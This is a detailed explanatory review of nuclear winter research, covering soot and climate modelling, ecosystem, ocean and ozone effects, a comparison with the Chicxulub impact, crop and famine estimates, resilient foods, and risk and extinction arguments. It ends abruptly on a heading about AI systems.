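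In all of these models, soot that stays in the stratosphere dims the whole planet, heats the air around it and reduces rainfall for years. They also all show land cooling two to four times as much as the ocean, with the most cooling in the interiors of northern continents. In the simulation by Mills and colleagues, northern mid-latitude land cooled by 1.5 to 5 °C in summer and 2 to 8 °C in winter, while the ocean surface cooled by 0.5 to 1 °C. In models where most of the soot stays up, global cooling peaks two or three years after the loss of sunlight peaks. How long the cold lasts, how rainfall changes in a particular country and whether a multiyear El Niño follows are much less certain.

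### The 2025 review and the United Nations panel

The US Congress ordered the National Academies' study in a defense law for 2021. The committee first examined classified models of what nuclear explosions and their fires emit, then reviewed the open research on everything that follows.

The National Academies committee assessed how well scientists understand each step and found that they understand climate much better than fires and human behavior. It ran no simulations and did not connect its four war scenarios to outcomes, so the study does not estimate how much a war with 2,000 or 400 warheads would cool the Earth. It also left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its assignment. The committee concluded that nobody can yet calculate the precise consequences of any given war.

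The committee's verdict is fair. It found no error that would remove the effect, so the verdict does not support the claim that nuclear winter has been disproved. It also does not support treating 150 Tg of soot as the expected result of a large war.

The National Academies mainly recommend a linked series of model comparisons, in which several groups simulate the same case and see where their results differ. Climate scientists have compared global warming models this way for decades. Fire researchers would agree on a low and a high estimate of emissions. Plume modelers would use both to produce a range of smoke heights, and climate modelers would use that range to produce their own results for crop and ecosystem researchers. Fixing the inputs at each stage would show how much of the disagreement arises there. The committee also wants each climate model run many times with different soot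 sizes, heights and compositions, to find out which conclusions hold throughout. It asked US agencies to coordinate the work but did not rank its recommendations, which gives the agencies little help in deciding what to fund first.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to create an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, the first such UN study since the late 1980s. The Secretary-General appointed the members in July 2025, and their report is due in 2027. It is meant to cover the physical effects and social consequences, from the first days to decades later.

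## What darkness and cold do to ecosystems

Plants and plankton under a layer of smoke get less light, colder air or water and, on land, less rain. The smoke also destroys ozone, which exposes them to stronger ultraviolet light. In the largest wars this effect comes last, because the ground stays shaded until the smoke thins.

### The light a leaf needs to break even

A leaf makes sugar only in the light, but it burns sugar day and night to stay alive. The light level at which gain and loss balance is its compensation point. In dim light photosynthesis increases in proportion to the light, so the balance comes at

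$I_c = \dfrac{R}{\alpha}$

where $R$ is the rate at which the leaf burns sugar and $\alpha$ is the sugar it makes per unit of light. Below $I_c$ the leaf lives on its reserves.

Botanists measure the light available for photosynthesis in micromoles of photons per square meter per second. Full midday sun supplies about 2,000. Leaves that grew in the sun typically need 10 to 20, or 0.5 to 1 percent of full sun, to make as much sugar as they burn, and shade leaves need 1 to 5. A whole plant needs more than a single leaf does, because its roots and wood also burn sugar and its leaves make none at night.

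*Climate change from soot injections at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, from the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR, uses a similar limit, with photosynthesis stopping when sunlight falls below 1 percent of its normal daytime level. That is still about 10,000 times as bright as a full moon. The figure is a rule of thumb, and species will differ.

With 5 Tg of soot from a nuclear war, the ground still gets about 94 percent of its normal sunlight in the second year. With 150 Tg, the light that plants can use falls from a global average of 62 watts per square meter to 25 in the year after the war, according to a simulation that the National Academies cite. That is 40 percent of normal, or about 40 times the 1 percent limit. By the formula for absorption of an overhead beam, it would take an even layer of about 310 to 430 Tg of soot to leave 1 percent of normal light. The true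 mass is probably higher, because at 150 Tg more light reaches the ground in climate models than the formula predicts.

Some places are darker than average, including parts of the polar regions that get less than 5 percent of their normal sunlight in the first summer after a 150 Tg war. Even light far above the break-even level can be too little for normal growth. The 2021 study that described the "Nuclear Niño" calculated both light and plankton growth for the eastern equatorial Pacific, one of the most productive parts of the ocean. The table gives its results for one to two years after the war, as the National Academies report them.

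| Soot (Tg) | Usable light (W/m²) | Light lost | Plankton growth (g of carbon per m² per year) | Growth lost | Years until the light recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | – | 245 | – | – |
| 27 | 62 | 21% | 185 | 24% | 6 |
| 47 | 52 | 33% | 175 | 29% | 8 |
| 150 | 35 | 55% | 125 | 49% | 10 |

Growth falls roughly in proportion to the light. The ocean surface there also warms and receives less iron from below, but these changes affect growth less than the dimming does.

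A plankton cell has an extra problem, because moving water carries it up and down. The average light it gets in a mixed layer of depth $z$ is

$\bar{I} = \dfrac{I_0}{kz}\left(1 - e^{-kz}\right)$

where $I_0$ is the light at the surface and $k$ describes how quickly the water absorbs it. In fairly clear water, with $k$ at 0.04 per meter, a cell in a layer 100 m deep gets about 25 percent of the surface light. If the layer deepens to 1,000 m, the cell gets 2.5 percent. Dim the surface to 40 percent of normal as well, and the cell is left with 1 percent of the old surface light. Cold water at the surface is heavy and sinks, so a nuclear winter deepens the mixing just when the light is weakest.

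### Frost and short summers

The harm from cold depends heavily on its timing. A northern conifer that survives −40 °C in January can lose its new shoots to a few degrees of frost in June, because trees harden against cold in autumn and lose that protection in spring. The summer frosts of a 150 Tg war would therefore reach northern plants when they are least protected.

A smaller war would mainly shorten the growing season. Suppose the daily average temperature in a hypothetical northern forest swings smoothly from −17 °C in midwinter to 17 °C in midsummer. If its trees grow only above 5 °C, the growing season lasts about 148 days. The 1.5 to 5 °C of summer cooling that Mills and colleagues found for 5 Tg of soot would shorten the season to between 137 and 109 days, and 12 °C of cooling would eliminate it.

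A brief cold spell usually does little lasting damage. The National Academies describe a week in the New Mexico drylands when the temperature fell to −31 °C without changing which plants grew there or how abundant they were. Plants can regrow from seeds and roots, and many animals survive as eggs or larvae or move back in from elsewhere. Several summers in a row too dark or cold for plants to grow would do more harm, because each one uses up reserves without replacing them, and nobody knows how long seeds and roots would last.

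*Forest Resource Availability after Nuclear War or Other Sun-Blocking Catastrophes*, by Winstead and Jacobson, notes that few studies of nuclear winter have looked at forests on their own, and that most treat them as a side effect of the climate or as a competitor to farmland.

### Why some drylands might grow more

Cooling reduces both rainfall and the water that soil loses through evaporation and plants' leaves, so less rain doesn't always dry the soil. Cold and temperate forests generally have enough water, so the National Academies expect them to grow less as summers shorten. In grasslands and deserts, where lack of water limits growth, evaporation could fall more than rainfall, and plants could grow more.

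The review's main evidence is a 1996 analysis of 296 sites on the Great Plains of the United States, which found that among sites with similar rainfall, the cooler ones grew more grass. This is weak evidence for how drylands would respond to a nuclear winter, because the cooler sites had always been cool and sunny, while smoke would suddenly bring cold and dim light to plants suited to warmth. The review is also inconsistent, since it says in one passage that drylands "will benefit" and in another that the effect is uncertain.

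A rough comparison supports the more cautious reading. In the 5 Tg case, rainfall drops by 5 to 7 percent, and sunlight, which supplies most of the energy for evaporation, drops by about 6 percent. The effects of these changes on soil moisture nearly cancel, so whether the soil gets wetter or drier would depend on the season and the place. In the 150 Tg case, rainfall and sunlight both fall by around 60 percent, but frozen plants can make little use of moisture in the soil.

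Nobody has modeled what a nuclear war would do to lakes and rivers. Ash and eroded soil would cloud the water near burned areas, and their nutrients could feed toxic algae.

### The ocean after 150 Tg of soot

*A New Ocean State After Nuclear War* (Harrison and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of marine life. It simulates the 150 Tg war and several smaller ones with a model that combines the climate, ocean chemistry and three broad types of phytoplankton, the drifting microscopic algae at the base of the marine food web.

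In a simulation with 150 Tg of soot, global phytoplankton growth fell by nearly half within months and stayed 20 to 40 percent below normal for more than four years. The decline was largest in the far North Atlantic, where the water mixed to a depth of over 1,000 m and growth fell by more than 95 percent in the first year. The next two spring blooms there were about 75 and 33 percent smaller than normal. In the Sargasso Sea, a warm and nutrient-poor part of the Atlantic, growth fell by about 30 percent in the first year, and later summer blooms were up to twice their normal size.

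The Sargasso Sea recovered so quickly because its algae normally lack nutrients more than light. The deeper mixing brought up nitrate, and within two to three years the average concentration at the surface had risen by about 30 percent. By the time sunlight returned to normal, the ocean as a whole was about 6 percent more productive than before the war.

Little of this gain occurred at high latitudes. Large algae called diatoms do well in dim, nutrient-rich water, and their total mass was 50 percent above normal in the third year. Dead algae carry iron down as they sink, and many cold seas have little of it. In a related fisheries model, the amount of fish in the sea was about 20 percent below normal over the first decade, then about 15 percent above normal by year 15. The model assumes that marine life adapts at once to the new temperatures, so it understates the early loss.

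In other simulations reviewed by the National Academies, regional wars that put 5 to 47 Tg of soot into the atmosphere reduced total ocean growth by 3 to 20 percent. With 27 Tg, growth fell by 25 to 50 percent in the normally rich northern waters of the Atlantic and Pacific.

Cold water also holds more carbon dioxide, which changes the ocean's chemistry. The water becomes slightly less acidic for about ten years, with the average pH rising by at most 0.05. Even so, shells and coral skeletons dissolve more easily, because the water contains less of the mineral they are made from relative to what it can hold. This ratio fell by 0.35 with 150 Tg and did not recover within 15 years. The review also gives a regional pH increase of 0.6 for a 47 Tg war, which is probably a misprint, as it is 12 times the largest global average increase.

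Harrison and colleagues expect the extra Arctic sea ice to last for thousands of years, longer than the centuries the deep water takes to recover. The simulation covers only 30 years, so the sea ice figure is an extrapolation. The early loss of growth is much better supported because it follows almost directly from the loss of light.

### Stronger ultraviolet light

Sunlight keeps making the stratosphere's protective ozone out of oxygen, and chemical reactions keep destroying it. In one of these reactions a single oxygen atom meets an ozone molecule, and the two become ordinary oxygen:

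$\mathrm{O} + \mathrm{O_3} \rightarrow 2\,\mathrm{O_2}$

This reaction runs about four times as fast at 27 °C as at −23 °C, so hot smoke reduces ozone. In a 2008 simulation of 5 Tg of soot, the air near the top of the stratosphere warmed by about 80 °C. A warmer stratosphere can also hold more water vapor, and fragments of water molecules destroy ozone in cycles that repeat many times.

In the 1980s researchers attributed ozone loss after a nuclear war to nitrogen oxides, gases that form in the heat of the fireball. A 1985 estimate put the loss from a 6,500-megaton war at 17 percent within a year, not counting any effect from smoke. In 2021 Bardeen and colleagues ran the first modern simulation to include smoke, its shading and these gases together, and found that the gases added only about 5 percent to the loss. The table combines their results with the starting dates from *Climate change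 from nuclear war's smoke could threaten global food supplies* (2021), a news article about the study.

| | 5 Tg of soot | 150 Tg of soot |
|---|---|---|
| Peak loss of ozone, global average | 25% | 75% |
| Time until ozone recovers | 12 years | 15 years |
| Start of the extra ultraviolet light | within a year | after about 8 years |
| Increase at the surface | 5–10% | 10–20% |
| Duration of the increase | 2–6 years | about 4 years |

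Increasing the soot thirtyfold only triples the ozone loss. The smoke would at first block the extra ultraviolet light, so plants and algae would be exposed to it after much of the smoke had cleared, just as they began to regrow.

The increases in the table are modest because they cover all ultraviolet light, most of which ozone hardly absorbs. The UV Index rises far more because it gives more weight to the short wavelengths that burn skin. The World Health Organization calls 11 and above extreme. In the 150 Tg simulation, the index passed 35 in the tropics after about three years and stayed above that level for four years. For 5 Tg, Mills and colleagues found summer index values 30 to 80 percent above normal at mid-latitudes in the third year.

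Extra ultraviolet light can slow the growth of algae and change their composition, which affects the animals that eat them. Some algae grow chalky shells that partially protect them, but the change in ocean chemistry threatens those shells. The National Academies note that most models cannot combine ultraviolet damage with changes in acidity, so the simulated ocean losses leave out at least one source of harm.

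All of these estimates of ozone loss assume that the smoke is pure black carbon, which would make them too high. But in the Australian fires of 2019–20, about 1 Tg of mostly organic smoke destroyed 3 to 5 percent of the ozone over southern mid-latitudes through reactions on the particles' surfaces. The National Academies scaled this up to 5 Tg of smoke and consider a loss of 10 to 25 percent plausible at mid-latitudes. No simulation of nuclear war had included those reactions, so a substantial loss of ozone is likely even if city smoke contains less black carbon than the models assume.

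### The asteroid impact 66 million years ago

The one well-documented case of a mass extinction under a dark sky followed an asteroid impact 66 million years ago. The asteroid, about 10 km wide, struck what is now Chicxulub on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, and about three quarters of all species disappeared.

All dinosaurs except birds died out, along with the ammonites (shelled relatives of squid) and most of the chalky plankton near the ocean surface. Some birds and small mammals survived, as did crocodiles, turtles and many other freshwater animals. Life on the deep-sea floor changed much less. The pattern fits a collapse of photosynthesis, since many of the survivors could live on seeds, insects or dead matter, or go a long time without food. Plants came back from seeds, spores and roots. Milligan (2019) describes a worldwide layer rich in fern spores that probably formed within about a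 thousand years of the impact. Ferns spread quickly over bare ground, so the layer suggests that other vegetation had died back nearly everywhere.

The Chicxulub impact put soot, fine rock dust and sulfur into the air. Bardeen and colleagues (2017) used an estimate of 15,000 Tg of soot, based on the amount left in the rock layer from the time of the impact. Senel and colleagues (2023) estimated about 2,000,000 Tg of fine rock dust. Estimates of the sulfur have fallen from about 325,000 Tg (Artemieva and colleagues, 2017) to about 67,000 Tg (Rodiouchkina and colleagues, 2025).

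Bardeen and colleagues simulated the soot from the Chicxulub impact without the dust or sulfate. In their simulation, it was too dark for photosynthesis anywhere on Earth for more than a year, and the land cooled by as much as 28 °C and the oceans by 11 °C. Soot alone would have been enough to cause the extinctions if the estimated mass is right, but this simulation can't show that it mattered more than the dust. Tabor and colleagues (2020) compared soot, dust and sulfate in one climate model and found that soot had the strongest effect on light, because it absorbs much of the light that reaches it.

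Senel and colleagues reached a different conclusion after measuring dust grains from a site in North Dakota. The grains were mostly 0.8 to 8 micrometers wide, finer than earlier work had assumed. In their simulation, the dust stayed in the air for up to 15 years, cooled the surface by as much as 15 °C and stopped photosynthesis for almost two years.

The masses of dust and soot alone cannot settle the dispute, because either would have blackened the sky at first. If all the dust consisted of grains 4 micrometers wide, the geometric formula for extinction gives an optical depth of about 1,100, compared with 285 for the soot. The answer depends on which stayed up longer in large enough amounts. That depends on grain sizes and clumping, which researchers have to infer from a thin layer of rock.

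*Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary* (2016) argues that soot drove the extinction through climate changes that differed by latitude, with milder cooling than others had found and enough light for photosynthesis to continue. If dust did most of the killing instead, the impact is a poor guide to what soot would do in a nuclear winter. But a smaller amount of soot could be more dangerous than the other studies imply if soot killed without darkness.

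### A hundred times less soot

A large war is usually modeled as producing 150 Tg of soot, a hundredth of the estimate for the impact, and it would release far less dust and sulfur. In simulations of soot alone, some effects of the two events differ by much less than a factor of a hundred and others by more.

| | 150 Tg of soot | 15,000 Tg of soot |
|---|---|---|
| Usable light in the first year | about 40% of normal | practically none |
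| Peak cooling of the ocean surface | about 6 °C | 11 °C |
| Peak cooling of the land | roughly 12–17 °C | 28 °C |
| Too dark for photosynthesis | about a year in the far North Atlantic | more than a year worldwide |

The land cooling figure for 150 Tg is a rough estimate from the global and ocean cooling. The war causes more than half as much cooling as the impact, because cooling levels off once most of the sunlight is gone. The two differ far more in light, since the war leaves 40 percent of sunlight, which is enough for photosynthesis, and the impact leaves less than 1 percent, which is not.

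The length of the darkness doesn't follow the mass either. If soot leaves the air with a residence time $\tau$, the time until the sky is bright enough for photosynthesis is

$t = \tau \ln\dfrac{M_0}{M_c}$

where $M_0$ is the starting mass and $M_c$ the mass at which plants just break even. With $M_c$ at 400 Tg, an injection of 15,000 Tg keeps the world dark for 3.6 residence times, and doubling it adds only another 0.7. Below 400 Tg there is no worldwide darkness at all. A hundredth of the impact's soot therefore can't be expected to cause a hundredth of its extinctions. Most of the increase in damage probably comes somewhere between a few hundred and a few thousand teragrams, a range that no proposed nuclear war reaches.

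The comparison has other limits. Falling debris heated the air after the impact, and the sulfur caused acid rain, so darkness and cold were not the only causes of death. The world was also much warmer then. Forests grew near the poles and lived through months of darkness every winter, which may have helped some plants survive the darkness after the impact.

### Lost growth, local loss and extinction

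Ecologists distinguish a loss of growth, which ends when light and warmth return, from the loss of a species. A species lost from one area, called a local extinction, can return if it survives elsewhere, but a global extinction is permanent. In a mass extinction, a large share of the world's species disappears within a geologically short time.

The evidence suggests that 5 Tg of soot would reduce growth for several years, by a few percent across the ocean and by more in cold forests. Some populations already close to their limits would probably die out locally. The cooling would be a few times that of the Pinatubo eruption, which is not known to have caused any extinctions through its effect on the climate.

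At 150 Tg, local extinctions over large areas look very likely. Summer frost would reach plants and animals that have never needed to tolerate it, and shallow seas would cool much more than the open ocean. In the simulation by Harrison and colleagues, the South China Sea cooled by more than 25 °C in the worst month. Corals, shellfish and other immobile animals could not escape the cold, and Harrison and colleagues think it possible that some marine species with small ranges would die out altogether. Some land species could surely die out too, though nobody has estimated how many. The simulations don't support a mass extinction on the scale of Chicxulub, because enough light for photosynthesis remains over most of the planet. They don't rule out a smaller mass extinction, since none of them tracks individual species.

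Most research on climate and living things concerns slow warming, and the National Academies warn against simply reversing its results to predict the effects of cooling. Warming over a century gives populations time to move or adapt. In a nuclear winter, ecosystems would have to survive most of the cooling within a few years and then a gradual rewarming. Ocean models are also poorly suited to sudden cooling, because they are tuned to present conditions and rarely allow organisms to adapt or evolve. The Academies recommend building new models of sudden cooling and testing them against volcanic eruptions and rare cold extremes.

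People's responses would also affect ecosystems. If farmers had to abandon fields in the north, wild species could move in, and the extra habitat might slow the existing decline of some of them. The lost harvests could also push farmers to clear tropical forest, where far more species live, and cause extinctions in places the frost never reached.

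## How risk researchers get from cooling to deaths

In a large nuclear winter, far more people would die of hunger than from the explosions. To estimate the deaths from hunger, researchers feed the temperature, sunlight and rainfall from a climate model into a crop model, which calculates harvests around the world. They convert the harvests into calories for each country. Then they make assumptions about trade, livestock, food stocks and rationing, and work out how many people would be left without enough to eat.

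In the best-known study, published in Nature Food in 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

### From cold to lost harvests

A crop needs a certain amount of warmth to ripen, which agronomists add up in degree-days:

$G = \sum_{\text{days}} \max(0,\ T - T_b)$

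Here $T$ is the day's average temperature and $T_b$ is the temperature below which the crop stops developing. Suppose a variety of maize needs 1,500 degree-days above 8 °C. At a steady 20 °C it gains 12 degree-days a day and ripens in 125 days. If the air is 3 °C colder, it needs 167 days, so a frost after 150 days would destroy it before it ripened. A variety that needs only 1,200 degree-days would ripen in 133 days at the colder temperature, though faster varieties usually yield less. A few degrees of cooling can therefore wipe out a harvest near the cold edge of a crop's range but do much less harm in the tropics.

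Xia and colleagues simulated maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat in six scenarios with soot injected into the atmosphere. Average temperatures over cropland fell by up to 1.5 °C with 5 Tg of soot and up to 14.8 °C with 150 Tg. With 5 Tg, the calories from these crops fell by an average of 7 percent over the first five years. With 47 Tg they fell by up to 50 percent, and with 150 Tg by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. They assumed that winter wheat would decline as much as spring wheat, although it grows through colder months, and that all other crops would decline by the average of the four simulated crops.

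Results from other crop models are similar. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025) simulated six crops with a different model and found losses of 23 percent with 16 Tg, 53 percent with 47 Tg and 85 percent with 150 Tg when conditions were at their worst.

Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, studied only maize, at 38,572 locations according to Gizmodo. Annual production fell by 7 percent with 5 Tg of soot and 80 percent with 150 Tg, and took 7 to 12 years to recover. Unlike Xia's team, they included UV-B, a band of ultraviolet light that damages plants. UV-B damage peaked six to eight years after the war and could reduce annual production by another 7 percent. Gizmodo gives a worst-case loss of 87 percent, which looks like the sum of the 80 percent loss and the UV-B loss. The two probably wouldn't peak together, though, because the cold is worst in the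 first few years.

Switching to faster-ripening maize as temperatures changed raised production by 10 percent over the recovery period. If the harvest is 20 percent of normal, that gain brings it only to 22 percent. Farmers might not get the seed, because they would suddenly need large amounts of varieties that few people grow in their region. Shi and colleagues propose preparing "Agricultural Resilience Kits" in advance, with seeds and instructions suited to each region.

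For the smallest war, Xia's crop losses may be too low. Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) ran six crop models for a 5 Tg war and found average five-year losses of 13 percent for maize, 11 percent for wheat, 3 percent for rice and 17 percent for soybeans. Combined losses in a single year reached 12 percent, about four times the largest on record. Their climate simulation was somewhat colder than most, with 1.8 °C of global cooling.

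The close agreement at 150 Tg offers limited reassurance because most crop models were developed for present or warmer climates, and nobody can test them against cooling this large and sudden. Xia's model also leaves out killing frosts and the loss of pollinating insects.

### From harvests to hungry people

The food calculation starts from the world's food supply in 2010, which was 2,855 kilocalories per person per day. Households wasted about 20 percent of it. Xia and colleagues first removed international trade, leaving each country with only the food it produced. They then reduced crops and fish according to the models, and livestock according to the loss of pasture and feed. Wild sea fish supply only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories, so even a good catch would add little.

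They then assumed that people eat all stored food in the first year, and counted who could be fed at the end of the second. Each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest. If a country of $P$ people has $c$ kilocalories per person, and $c$ is below 1,911, the number without food is

$N = P\left(1 - \dfrac{c}{1{,}911}\right)$

Suppose that two countries of equal size produce 3,000 and 1,000 kilocalories per person. They average 2,000, enough for everyone. Without trade, 48 percent of the people in the second country starve while the first has a surplus.

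The table gives the study's results for the case where people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. The last column is a rough calculation of how many people would lack food if the whole world shared it evenly. The calculation subtracts the 20 percent wasted from the 2010 supply, applies the study's change in calories and divides by 1,911.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Change in world calories, year 2 | Without food, no trade | Without food, even sharing |
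|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | +14% | 255 million | none |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −6% | 926 million | none |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion | 0.1 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion | 0.9 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion | 4.9 billion |

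In the smallest war, the end of trade causes the famine. The world has more calories for people than before the war, because they eat grain that used to go to animals, but 255 million people in importing countries have no food. By the study's figures, ending trade in 2010 without a war would have left about 5 percent of people, or 350 million, without enough food.

The figure of more than 2 billion deaths comes from the 37 and 47 Tg wars, not the familiar 5 Tg case. The 47 Tg war uses 500 nuclear weapons on cities, but India and Pakistan had only about 330 between them in 2023, so they could not have fought it. The 37 Tg war would use three-quarters of their weapons on cities, each with a yield of 100 kilotons. Even in that war, sharing food worldwide would cut the number of people without food by more than half.

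The figure of more than 5 billion depends mostly on the 150 Tg of soot and hardly at all on trade. With the lower emission factor and only half of the fuel burning, the same 4,400 weapons would produce about 35 Tg. That is close to the 37 Tg row, where about 2 billion people would lack food instead of 5 billion.

Assuming that food trade stops completely is pessimistic but plausible for the larger wars. Governments have restricted exports in much smaller food crises, and exporters might have little left to sell. In a network model of trade in the four main crops, most countries lost 50 to 100 percent of their imports after a 37 Tg war, mainly because the cold ruined harvests in the main exporting countries. Within each country, however, Xia's team assumed nearly perfect rationing. Hoarding and unequal incomes would probably leave more people hungry.

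The calculation also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination and ultraviolet damage, all of which would make the famine worse. It leaves out farmers switching crops and new sources of food, which would make the famine milder, and it still counts people killed in the war among those who need food.

Hunger would vary greatly by country. With 150 Tg of soot, available calories fall by 99 percent or more in the United States, Russia and China, but by 65 percent in India. Australia does much better because wheat supplies almost half of its calories once trade ends, and spring wheat there grows nearly as well as before, or better. The result for Australia depends on one crop in one model and leaves out refugees.

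### What people could do about it

In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues asked how many people the world could feed after a nuclear war that put 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, if it changed how it produces and uses food. Most of the team belongs to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which develops and promotes foods for such emergencies.

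Their optimization model allocates the available food month by month. The table gives the share of the population that could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month. Each row adds measures to the one above.

| Measures | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste, and edible feed and biofuel crops go to people after 6 to 12 months | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stocks for the coldest years | 37% | – |
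| Priority for people over animals and biofuels | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

Resilient foods are those that people can produce with little sunlight or in the cold. The study includes seaweed, sugar made from wood and other plant fiber in converted paper mills, protein from microbes that feed on natural gas, greenhouse crops, and cold-tolerant crops on existing farmland. These foods add 17 percentage points without trade and 40 with it, because trade lets countries that can make them supply those that can't.

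The 109 percent is a best case. It assumes that $30 million to $300 million is spent on preparation before the war, and that factories, banks and currencies keep working after it. The greenhouses alone would cover 190 million hectares, nearly the area of Mexico. Rivers and colleagues leave out the loss of trade in fertilizer and seeds, frozen water pipes, continued fighting and economic collapse. They describe their figures as an upper bound on survival. In their simulation without trade, Nigeria runs short of food within six months, before the new foods can help much.

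Growing different crops in different places would require less new industry. Blouin and colleagues estimate that this could roughly double food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. By their figures, a harvest that has fallen to 15 percent of normal would still be 70 percent below normal after doubling.

People need nutrients as well as calories. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether resilient foods could provide a balanced diet after a nuclear war that put 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere. It lists the condition of industry, energy and trade as major uncertainties, along with government policies that worsen shortages.

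New Zealand is a useful test because it is far from likely targets and would cool less than most countries. In *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023) looked for the combination of frost-resistant crops that would feed the whole country from the least land. They assumed that all trade ends, including with Australia. The best combination was wheat and carrots. But New Zealand's current output of all frost-resistant crops would fall 26 percent short of its needs even without a nuclear winter. If 150 Tg of soot cut yields by 61 percent, the shortfall would be 71 percent.

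In normal times, New Zealand's food exports contain 3.9 times the energy that New Zealanders eat, so even a 61 percent loss would leave one and a half times as much as they need. But most of the exported food is dairy, and dairy farming depends on imported diesel and fertilizer, daily milk collection and large factories. Farmers could instead grow far more wheat and carrots, but those crops also depend on imported seed, fuel and machine parts.

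Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, examined how a city could feed itself if it could no longer import fuel. They studied Palmerston North, New Zealand, whose population of about 90,000 is close to the world median for cities. In a normal climate, farming all of the city's gardens, parks and sports fields could feed 20 percent of its people. Another 1,140 hectares of potatoes nearby could feed the rest. Growing the potatoes would take about 135,000 liters of fuel a year, which 110 hectares of canola could supply as biodiesel. The city would need considerably more land in a nuclear winter. The plan also depends on a working biodiesel refinery, and it would be harder to carry out in a denser city with less farmland nearby.

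### From separate steps to a probability

All of these studies start by assuming a particular war or loss of trade. To estimate the overall risk, researchers also need to know how likely each outcome is. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* explains that every step from the use of weapons to the effects on human society is uncertain.

Researchers usually combine such steps with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each step a range of possible values and a probability for each value. A computer then picks a random value for every step, calculates the deaths, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a probability distribution of deaths. The National Academies used the same technique on a small scale to estimate how much Australian wildfire smoke reached the stratosphere.

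An invented example with two steps shows why the average can mislead. Suppose a war's fires make 1, 10 or 100 Tg of soot, and 5, 20 or 80 percent of it reaches the stratosphere. If the three values at each step are equally likely and the steps are independent, there are nine equally likely outcomes.

| Soot from fires | 5% reaches the stratosphere | 20% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Tg | 0.05 Tg | 0.2 Tg | 0.8 Tg |
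| 10 Tg | 0.5 Tg | 2 Tg | 8 Tg |
| 100 Tg | 5 Tg | 20 Tg | 80 Tg |

The median outcome is 2 Tg, but the mean is 13 Tg. If each teragram causes 50 million deaths, roughly the rate in Xia's no-trade results for 5 to 47 Tg, the median is 100 million deaths and the mean is about 650 million. More than two-thirds of the mean comes from the worst outcome.

When many independent steps multiply, the logarithm of the result tends toward a bell curve. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$, then

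$\dfrac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}$

The mean is 1.6 times the median when $\sigma$ is 1 and 7.4 times when $\sigma$ is 2.

However, the steps may not be independent. Intense fires may burn more fuel and lift a larger share of the smoke. If in the example the smallest amount of soot always went with the smallest share, and the largest with the largest, the only outcomes would be 0.05, 2 and 80 Tg. The median would still be 2 Tg, but the mean would rise to 27 Tg. Two researchers could therefore agree about a typical war but disagree widely about the expected number of deaths.

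The annual risk also depends on the chance of war. Rivers and colleagues cite estimates of about 1 percent a year for nuclear war, 0.01 percent for a supervolcano and 0.0001 percent for a large asteroid or comet impact. Wilson and colleagues cite a range of 0.3 to 3 percent a year for nuclear war and suspect that it may now be too low. If the annual chance stayed constant, the chance of a nuclear war within a century would be 26 percent at 0.3 percent a year, 63 percent at 1 percent and 95 percent at 3 percent. At 1 percent a year, the invented example gives an average of 6.5 million deaths a year using the mean, but 1 million using the median.

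Such numbers are less certain than they look. In the 2024 RAND assessment for the US government, Willis and colleagues found estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to more than 80 percent. Human decisions can also change the risk quickly. The assessment therefore does not focus on probabilities, though it gives them where the evidence allows, as for asteroids and supervolcanoes.

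Willis and colleagues treat artificial intelligence partly as something that could increase other risks, including nuclear war. They call the likelihood of a catastrophe involving AI deeply uncertain and found little evidence or rigorous modeling from which to estimate it, so any number given for it is mostly a judgment.

### Could everyone die?

Even Xia's 150 Tg case leaves about 1.4 billion people with food at the end of the second year, so it does not predict extinction. Extinction would require everyone to die, including people in places such as Australia and New Zealand, where some farming would remain possible.

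Researchers describe the danger of nuclear war differently. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, says it is clearly a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one, and that people who say otherwise are sometimes careless. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly. Willis and colleagues write that billions could die indirectly and that severe ecological damage "could result in human extinction."

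Simulations offer little support for even the weak claim that cooling from soot could cause human extinction. With 150 Tg of soot, most of the planet still gets enough light for photosynthesis. Extinction would require much more soot than any proposed war scenario produces, or another cause of death that reached the survivors. RAND also considered extinction unlikely in its 2025 study of AI.

The disagreement is partly about the definition of "existential risk". Willis and colleagues use the term for human extinction, while many philosophers also include a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Under the broader definition, a war could leave hundreds of millions of people alive and still count as existential.

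Such a collapse could begin without total crop failure. Boyd and Wilson point out that famine has often contributed to the fall of societies. Survivors might have land but no fertilizer, fuel or spare parts, and fighting over food could destroy more of what remained. The collapse would be permanent only if every surviving society failed to rebuild over many generations, even after the climate had mostly recovered. One region that kept enough people, tools and knowledge to begin again would prevent that.

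Permanent collapse therefore seems more likely than direct extinction, but there is much less evidence for estimating how likely it is. Crop models can calculate how much wheat would grow in a cold year, but not whether a government would survive, whether neighbors would trade, or whether people would restart a fertilizer industry after a decade without one.

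## What an AI system would have to bring about

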